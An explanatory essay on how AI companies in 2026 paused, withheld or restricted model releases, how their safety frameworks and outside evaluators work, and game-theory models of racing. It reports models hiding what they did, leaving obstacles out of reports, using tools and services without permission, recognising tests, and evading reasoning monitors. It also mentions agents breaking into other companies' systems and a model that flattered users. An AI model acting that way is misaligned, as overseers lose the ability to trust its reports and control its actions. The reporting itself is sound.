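OpenAI made the most public refusal to release a finished model on 28 September 2026, during its second training pause, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

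Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, gives more detail from *The Wall Street Journal*. The model did not follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking permission. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and could have announced it at its developer conference the next day.

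The researchers had the facts in time, and the company acted on them when a launch was only weeks away. A visible act of caution was also useful to the company, because its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day and the disclosures about its agents on government websites were only days old. Jain called the company's bar extremely high, but outsiders do not know what it was or how far short of it the model fell.

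OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, 50 days after the refusal. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, which suggests that GPT-6.1 was never released. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Customers therefore got a better Astra two and a half to seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned.

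It is less clear whether they got a safer one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card, in which OpenAI reports its safety tests. The two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. This looks like a milder form of one of the faults that held GPT-6.1 back. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them.

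These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. To judge the refusal, a reader would want results for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. Without them, the reader can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the faults or accepted a smaller amount of the same behaviour.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Releasing a model can therefore speed up AI research too, because other developers can buy the same help. OpenAI's wording covers only models it has released, so an internal model may have reached the threshold earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz reports that the company had been using both models internally under controls similar to those for customers. The public learned of this internal use when the models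 came out, too late for outsiders to object to it.

### Anthropic's restricted and paused releases

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

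In a restricted release, the company gives the model to a small number of known users and can cut off any of them. The company still earns some money and learns how the model behaves in real work. The drawback is that the company decides who gets protected first. A large technology firm with a security team is an obvious choice, while a small hospital that runs old software has to wait for someone else to fix that software.

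Later in the year Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. He says the pause will end when the classifiers are better, but he doesn't give a test they must pass or a date there. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

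The release pause applies to models that already exist. The six-week delay applies to the start of pretraining for the next generation, and the release pause could end before or after it. Johnson's article confuses the two, as though Anthropic were holding a finished model back until January.

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. A company in a close race may therefore find it easier to give up a release than internal use. Some of the most visible precautions could leave the pace of research almost unchanged. Neither OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 nor Amodei's about the release pause makes clear whether employees kept working with the models.

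### Two releases that went ahead

When the commercial schedule comes first, a model can reach users before its safety review is finished. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Late that year Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards.

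The board did not meet one of the simplest requirements for a decision point, which is that work can't start without its approval. We can learn little from its later approval, because by then refusing would have meant withdrawing something already in use and admitting that a partner had broken the rules. The tests were small and Microsoft could have ended them quickly, so the direct harm was limited and the bad precedent mattered more.

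OpenAI put GPT-4o through a hurried safety review before releasing it in May 2024. *The Washington Post* reported that July that the team had about a week to test for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. No catastrophe followed, so the model was probably safe enough in that respect. But it would have been very hard for the testers to ask for another month after the company had sent out the party invitations.

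Compared with these cases, the decisions of 2026 look like an improvement. OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch, a step that the GPT-4o schedule had made very difficult. But the comparison may be misleading, because companies announce the releases they hold back and seldom announce the ones they rush. The public learned about Bing and GPT-4o from journalists and current or former employees, about a year and a half later in Bing's case. If a company rushed a release in the autumn of 2026, the public may not know yet.

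### What a company can take back

The consequences of a mistaken release depend on where the weights are. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the company controls or rents, and customers send it requests. The company can close an account, add a filter, restore an earlier version or switch the model off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

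Customer objections can make a model harder to withdraw than technical obstacles do. When OpenAI replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying users almost at once. A business that has built its software around a model has an even stronger reason to object. The developer also can't recall answers the model has already given. A rival can train its own model on a large collection of those answers, a method called distillation, and keep that model after losing access to the original. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2.

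A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of that model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about four and a half hours. If the company changes its mind the next day, it can delete the original files, but it can't find or erase the copies. It can also change the licence for later versions, but a licence won't stop criminals.

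Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded copy of a model. The filters on the developer's servers do not come with the weights, and a user can train the model a little more so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can warn people but cannot fix the copies they already have.

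A company has little control over who uses a model once its weights are outside the company. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models kept circulating. The same could happen to a model that a company never meant to release, if a thief or an AI agent copied its weights during internal use. Gangwar reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to guard against theft.

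Supporters of open weights value the same permanence. A hospital that runs its own copy does not depend on a company that might raise the price, change the model or close. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat one another's experiments years later. These benefits can easily outweigh the risk of releasing a model with modest abilities. But if a model is near a dangerous threshold, the developer's only chance to withhold the weights comes before the public has found out what the model can do.

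Open weights also limit how long other developers can keep a dangerous capability from spreading by restricting access to their own models. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If that holds for hacking, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had roughly that long to repair their software before anyone could download a comparable tool.

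## Company rules for stopping, and who checks them

In the pauses and refusals of 2026, executives mostly decided for themselves when to stop and start again. With an if-then commitment, a company tries to make that decision in advance. It writes down that if one of its models turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will take a stated precaution, or stop if it can't. People can agree on what to do when such an ability appears even if they disagree about how soon that will happen, and the company gives up nothing when it signs.

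METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first leading developer to adopt it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish such rules. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

### From a test result to a halt

Biological weapons are the usual example. The company first decides which ability would be dangerous, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Its staff then test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must take the promised precaution, perhaps filters that block harmful questions and tighter security around the weights. It has to halt only if the precaution isn't ready.

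People use their judgement at every step. They have to decide whether a model that answers exam questions about viruses could also guide a novice through months of laboratory work. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, or that the model recognised the test. They also have to decide whether the filters are good enough.

The first version of Anthropic's policy was meant to leave less room for this. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous ability. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase (6/4)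 to reach that ability.

That calculation requires someone to know how far a model is from the dangerous ability. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish one. It had also finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The next version of the policy dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The lapses were small and Anthropic reported them itself, but it found both rules hard to keep and replaced them with easier ones.

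The commitment affected a release in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons and so released the model with the stronger safeguards that the policy required. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by the public was the larger danger. That may well be right, but precautions are not really fixed in advance if the company can change them shortly before they apply.

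### Anthropic's promise in 2023 and its promise now

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Later versions kept the principle. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

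Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that arrangement. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding and include, for instance, a strong argument that even the most privileged insiders could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

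Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. They depend on a model being "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The first three rows of the table give the policy's terms. Anthropic did not write the last row, which covers the situation the other three leave out.

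| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
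| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor has weak safety measures | Nothing about delay |

The last row looks most like the present. Amodei says the leading American companies are a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close. It would also struggle to show that every competitor had strong safety measures, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems a few months ago.

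In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement to its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. It already had that freedom, as does every company. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December.

### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if one developer stops to install safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that the company would not help anyone by stopping training.

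*TIME* reported the change as the end of Anthropic's flagship safety pledge, and critics called it a broken promise, with good reason. Competition was already well known in 2023, and the promise was valuable because Anthropic made it anyway. Other people had relied on it. Some employees chose Anthropic because of its safety practices, and GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

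The timing also supports the critics' case. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that would have bound it to firm duties if a model crossed that threshold.

One reply is that the old promise was never absolute. In version 3.0, Anthropic described it as binding regardless of what other developers did, which slightly overstates how strict it was. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic had also always described the policy as a living document that its board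 could change.

Defenders of the new version also argue that company policies were mainly meant to test practices that governments could later require, and that this works even when the commitments are not strictly binding. Version 3.0 did add useful measures, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must say openly if its argument depends on rivals being just as dangerous.

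Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise before the promise had required a long halt. That is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it when it applied, but it leaves the public with much less to hold the company to. In a close race against less careful rivals, where the pledge mattered most, Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop and must instead explain why it is continuing.

### How Anthropic met its threshold for automated research

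Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

Progress is twice as fast when two years of normal progress happen in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not usually produce twice the progress.

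The definition changed twice in five months. In February it referred to a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July Anthropic excluded the case in which AI helps a great deal but the overall pace of progress stays level because something else has slowed down. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

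METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, and the threshold of two is well within the margin of error. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If AI already accounted for a tenth of the earlier pace, the pace without AI was 0.9 of it. Measured against that baseline, the same speed-up is 1.9 divided by 0.9, or about 2.1, which would put Anthropic above the threshold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that the threshold already looked crossed. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against the view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July.

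Zinner traces how Anthropic disclosed its conclusion in successive versions of the papers it filed to go public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the safety documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

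The two statements are compatible, since the policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. Counting expectations is sensible, because a faster pace shows up in test scores only months after the research behind them. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website, so people had to read a securities filing to learn whether a major AI safety threshold had been reached.

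The declaration did not lead to a halt. Under the policy, Anthropic's plan at this point is to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, pursue ambitious security research, and test the models' alignment and the company's safeguards more thoroughly. Anthropic had launched some of the security research by April. In November it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

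Even the outside review that the policy requires may not be due yet. Anthropic must have outsiders fully review a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming any existing model that had crossed it, so on a strict reading, none of its current models triggers the review.

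Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Twenty days after the declaration, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, which the published policy did not require it to do.

### OpenAI's halt and Google DeepMind's "may"

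OpenAI's Preparedness Framework looks stricter. The April 2025 version has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that a new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

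The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Under their written rules, OpenAI must stop unless it can justify an exception, while Anthropic may continue unless one of the special cases in its appendix applies. The difference was smaller in practice, because in August 2026 OpenAI's rule slowed its work on Astra without stopping all of it. OpenAI also writes the standard for ending a halt and judges whether it has met that standard, so it can keep a halt short if it is in a hurry.

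Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets earlier alerts so that staff have time to prepare. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company wrote that if precautions were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise tests. In later versions, it wrote that its response plan "may" involve a pause. The company also warns that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It therefore has about as much freedom as Anthropic does now, but it never made as firm a promise as Anthropic once did and has received much less criticism.

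### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One criterion was whether a company had a policy to pause development for as long as it could not achieve the safeguards it needed. The best score on this criterion was 50%, and eight of the twelve companies got 25% or less.

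A company could get half marks by promising to stop. To score higher, it also had to specify the capability level that would make it stop and explain how it would do so. No company had fully done this. Low scorers tended to write that they might consider a pause or would act as appropriate, or to leave unclear who would make the final decision. Any conduct is consistent with rules this vague, so a company can't break them.

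These scores measure companies' documents, and companies sometimes behave better than those documents require. Of the main stops in 2026, only the slowdown on Astra is known to have followed from a written threshold. The assessment also predates version 3.0, so Anthropic's score reflects a rule it has since replaced.

### Boards, founders and employees

A company's board should be the strongest enforcer of its stopping rules because it can normally dismiss the chief executive. But even a board with full legal power can lose if the staff and the largest investor side with the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI in a dispute that was not about a stopping rule. In November 2023, the directors removed Sam Altman and accused him of not being consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman was back within five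 days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, gained firmer powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the company to restructure. The committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. This power applies to releases, but much of the danger described in 2026 arose in training and internal use.

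At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decision on each risk report and on what the company does as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The board and the trust must approve in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. Requiring approval there makes sense because a company in a race will find that argument the most tempting.

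The trust's greatest power is electing a majority of the directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The board has to consult the trust on changes to the policy, but the trust can't veto them. The trust could try to stop a training run by replacing the directors, who could then replace Amodei, but that would be slow for a run that will be over in three months.

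Shareholders will have very little say. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders, through a holding company they own, will hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors that the trust elects. This protects Anthropic from investors who would punish a costly pause, but it also prevents investors from forcing one. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Similarly, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet.

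Employees have no formal vote, but they know what is happening and are hard to replace. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. It also shares complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 all regular staff were supposed to see them, but Anthropic restricted access because some of the contents had become too sensitive. That is still enough people to make a cover-up difficult. Employees can object to a breach, but most of the policy now consists of plans and judgements, which are harder to breach than a promise to stop.

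### What the evaluators inside Anthropic can do

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently. He said they would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

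These terms are better than the ones METR had before, as its other work on Anthropic that autumn shows.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, 20 October | Only the internal risk report | Veto it or remove passages; it did neither |
| Reports on AI-accelerated research, 5 November | The private risk report, other internal data and interviews with staff | Remove non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
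| Embedded team, from October | Much of what an employee can see | No veto over publication |

The first row counts in Anthropic's favour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and Anthropic let them publish that judgement with only minor wording changes. The second row is less encouraging, because the policy still forbids reviewers to disclose confidential details such as a model's size or cost. A right to publish is less useful if the company can first remove the evidence that would persuade a reader.

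Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company could not audit it. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with someone there, but it allows friendships. The field is so small that a rule against friendships might leave no qualified reviewers.

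METR's dependence on companies' goodwill may be the more serious problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with several companies, acknowledges that METR needs strong working relationships with them and that this affected how it designed the process. For example, METR let participants withdraw quietly. An evaluator that can work only by invitation has a reason to keep the companies it evaluates reasonably content, even if nobody asks it to.

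The evaluators can't make Anthropic stop. None of the duties Amodei listed includes ordering a halt, and Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority to order a bank to change what it does. METR can only tell Anthropic that the company is wrong and then tell the public.

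Publicity can still have an effect. Anthropic declared its threshold met five days after METR reported that the public version of the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had already warned that this might happen soon, so METR may not have caused the change, but after METR's report it would have been awkward to keep calling the question open.

Reviews also have to arrive in time. Under the policy, outsiders receive a risk report at about the same time as the board and the trust, after the chief executive has approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. METR's review of the section on automated research came out 113 days after the date the report applied to, which is about as long as the best models' time horizon takes to double. By the time the public could read an outside opinion on the July models, Anthropic was about to release much stronger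 ones. The embedded team can look at a model during training and could warn the company before the next run starts.

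## When it pays a company to wait

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone because it believed that a careful company that stops only lets careless ones take the lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is true. A company that delays bears all the losses from its delay, but a catastrophe at any company could ruin them all, so its rivals get much of the benefit of the added safety.

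### Two companies and one market

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that must each decide whether to start a risky training run now or wait for safety work to catch up. The market is worth 100. They split it equally if they do the same thing, but if only one goes ahead, it takes 80 and leaves 20. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both wait, 6% if one goes ahead and 10% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the market and costs each company a further loss, L. Each company's expected payoff is

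share × (1 − risk) − risk × L.

With L = 500, if both companies wait, each gets 50 × 0.98 − 0.02 × 500 = 39. The table gives all the results.

| | Birch waits | Birch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | 39 each | Alder −11.2, Birch 45.2 |
| Alder goes ahead | Alder 45.2, Birch −11.2 | −5 each |

If Birch waits, Alder does better by going ahead (45.2 against 39). If Birch goes ahead, Alder still does better by going ahead (−5 against −11.2). Birch reasons the same way, so both go ahead and get −5, even though both fully understand the danger and would have got 39 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

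Going ahead raises a company's expected market share by 26.2, whatever the other company does, and adds four percentage points to the risk. The company therefore prefers to wait only if 0.04 × L is more than 26.2, so L must be above 655. Above 655, each company waits even if the other doesn't.

The point at which it pays to wait would fall to 185 if a company going ahead alone won 60 instead of 80, because there would be less to gain by being first. It would fall to about 288 if each company that went ahead added eight points of risk instead of four, and it would double to 1,310 if the market were twice as large. Companies act on their own estimates of these numbers, so an optimistic company may go ahead when a pessimistic one with the same facts would wait.

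L is the hardest number to estimate. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a loss of five or six times the whole market has to include things that executives value beyond the company, such as their own lives. Harm to everybody else counts only if the executives care about it or the law makes them pay for it. The strict liability Aguirre proposes would raise L, but only up to the amount that would bankrupt the company.

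Real companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose Birch waits until it catches Alder cheating, then goes ahead for good. If Alder cheats, it gains 6.2 in that round and loses 44 in every later round. That is a strong reason to keep waiting if Birch notices quickly and both companies care about later rounds.

### A model of three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the dilemma in much more detail. Three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company picks a share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it. In the basic version, another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers.

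Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but it also means more months at each dangerous level. A catastrophe at one company destroys what all three companies have at stake. If they survive, arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's final value, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

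Gan works out how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. He measures danger as hazard, which adds up month by month, and a total hazard H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. For a racing company, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the sum is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, nobody could gain on anybody else, and each month would have to remove only 0.25%. A month of delay that would be well worth it for the industry can therefore be a bad bargain for each company in it.

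| Case in the model | Share of compute for safety | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 5% | 75.0% |
| All three race | 25% | 53.6% |
| One slows to the coordinated pace, two respond | 5% | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 47% |
| Common rule | 5% | 5.8% |
| Common rule | 25% | 4.1% |

If every company is forced to spend more on safety, the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which offsets part of the gain. Under the common rule, most of the improvement comes from slowing down, and the larger safety share lowers the risk only from 5.8% to 4.1%. When a single company slows down, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, but the industry gets only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

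The common rule stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and allows just 0.06% of compute for capability research. That doesn't quite halt the research, because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months a company has about 2,900 times the compute it started with, and 0.06% of that is more than its entire original supply.

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 75% starting risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of competition to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause such a race, but not whether it is that strong. When Gan starts from a risk of 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and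 a racing company requires about seven times as much from a month of delay as under the common rule, down from 33 times.

The results also depend on the assumption that AI becomes safer with time. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only add months of exposure, and companies in the model would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The comparison between cases is more reliable than the numbers. A common rule lowers the risk a great deal from either starting level. Gan tests restraint by one company only at the higher starting level, where it reduces risk less than a third as much as the same limit would if it applied to every company.

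### When slowing down can last without a law

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and can't react if a rival changes course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies see each other's progress and can change speed at any time, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster is possible only once the best model gets ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

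They look for equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither company can improve on by changing only its own. With racing, both always go at full speed. With pacing, a leader that is moderately ahead of safety stops until safety or its rival catches up, and in the end both advance at safety's rate. Profits rise at rate α with a company's own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Which strategies hold depends on where the danger of racing lies relative to two cutoffs:

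(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't, because the danger is too small to justify the lost growth. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a danger of 0.9. Against a rival determined to race, a company with a slight lead gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same, so the same company facing the same danger may do either.

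Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because a company that scales only as fast as safety improves then gives up less growth. At *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the industry puts off slowing down, models may get so far ahead of safety that even companies that follow the pacing strategy keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Within this middle range, the threat of a renewed race can deter both companies from speeding up, much as it does for Alder and Birch. Secrecy weakens the threat. If a company can hide its internal models for six months and safety advances at half the top speed, it can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Beyond a certain delay in detection, the threat no longer keeps the companies pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. That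 would require rivals to learn what the evaluators see, which the rules on confidential information at Anthropic may prevent.

The two papers disagree about voluntary restraint largely because of this difference in design. Gan finds that a voluntary promise to slow down would not hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that it can hold if companies watch each other and the danger is high enough. Their model also has weaknesses. It includes only two companies, and it assumes that both know exactly how large the danger is and that safety progresses at the same rate whatever they do.

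### Four chief executives agree in one day

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. (Hassabis chairs DeepMind, so strictly speaking only three of the four run their companies.)

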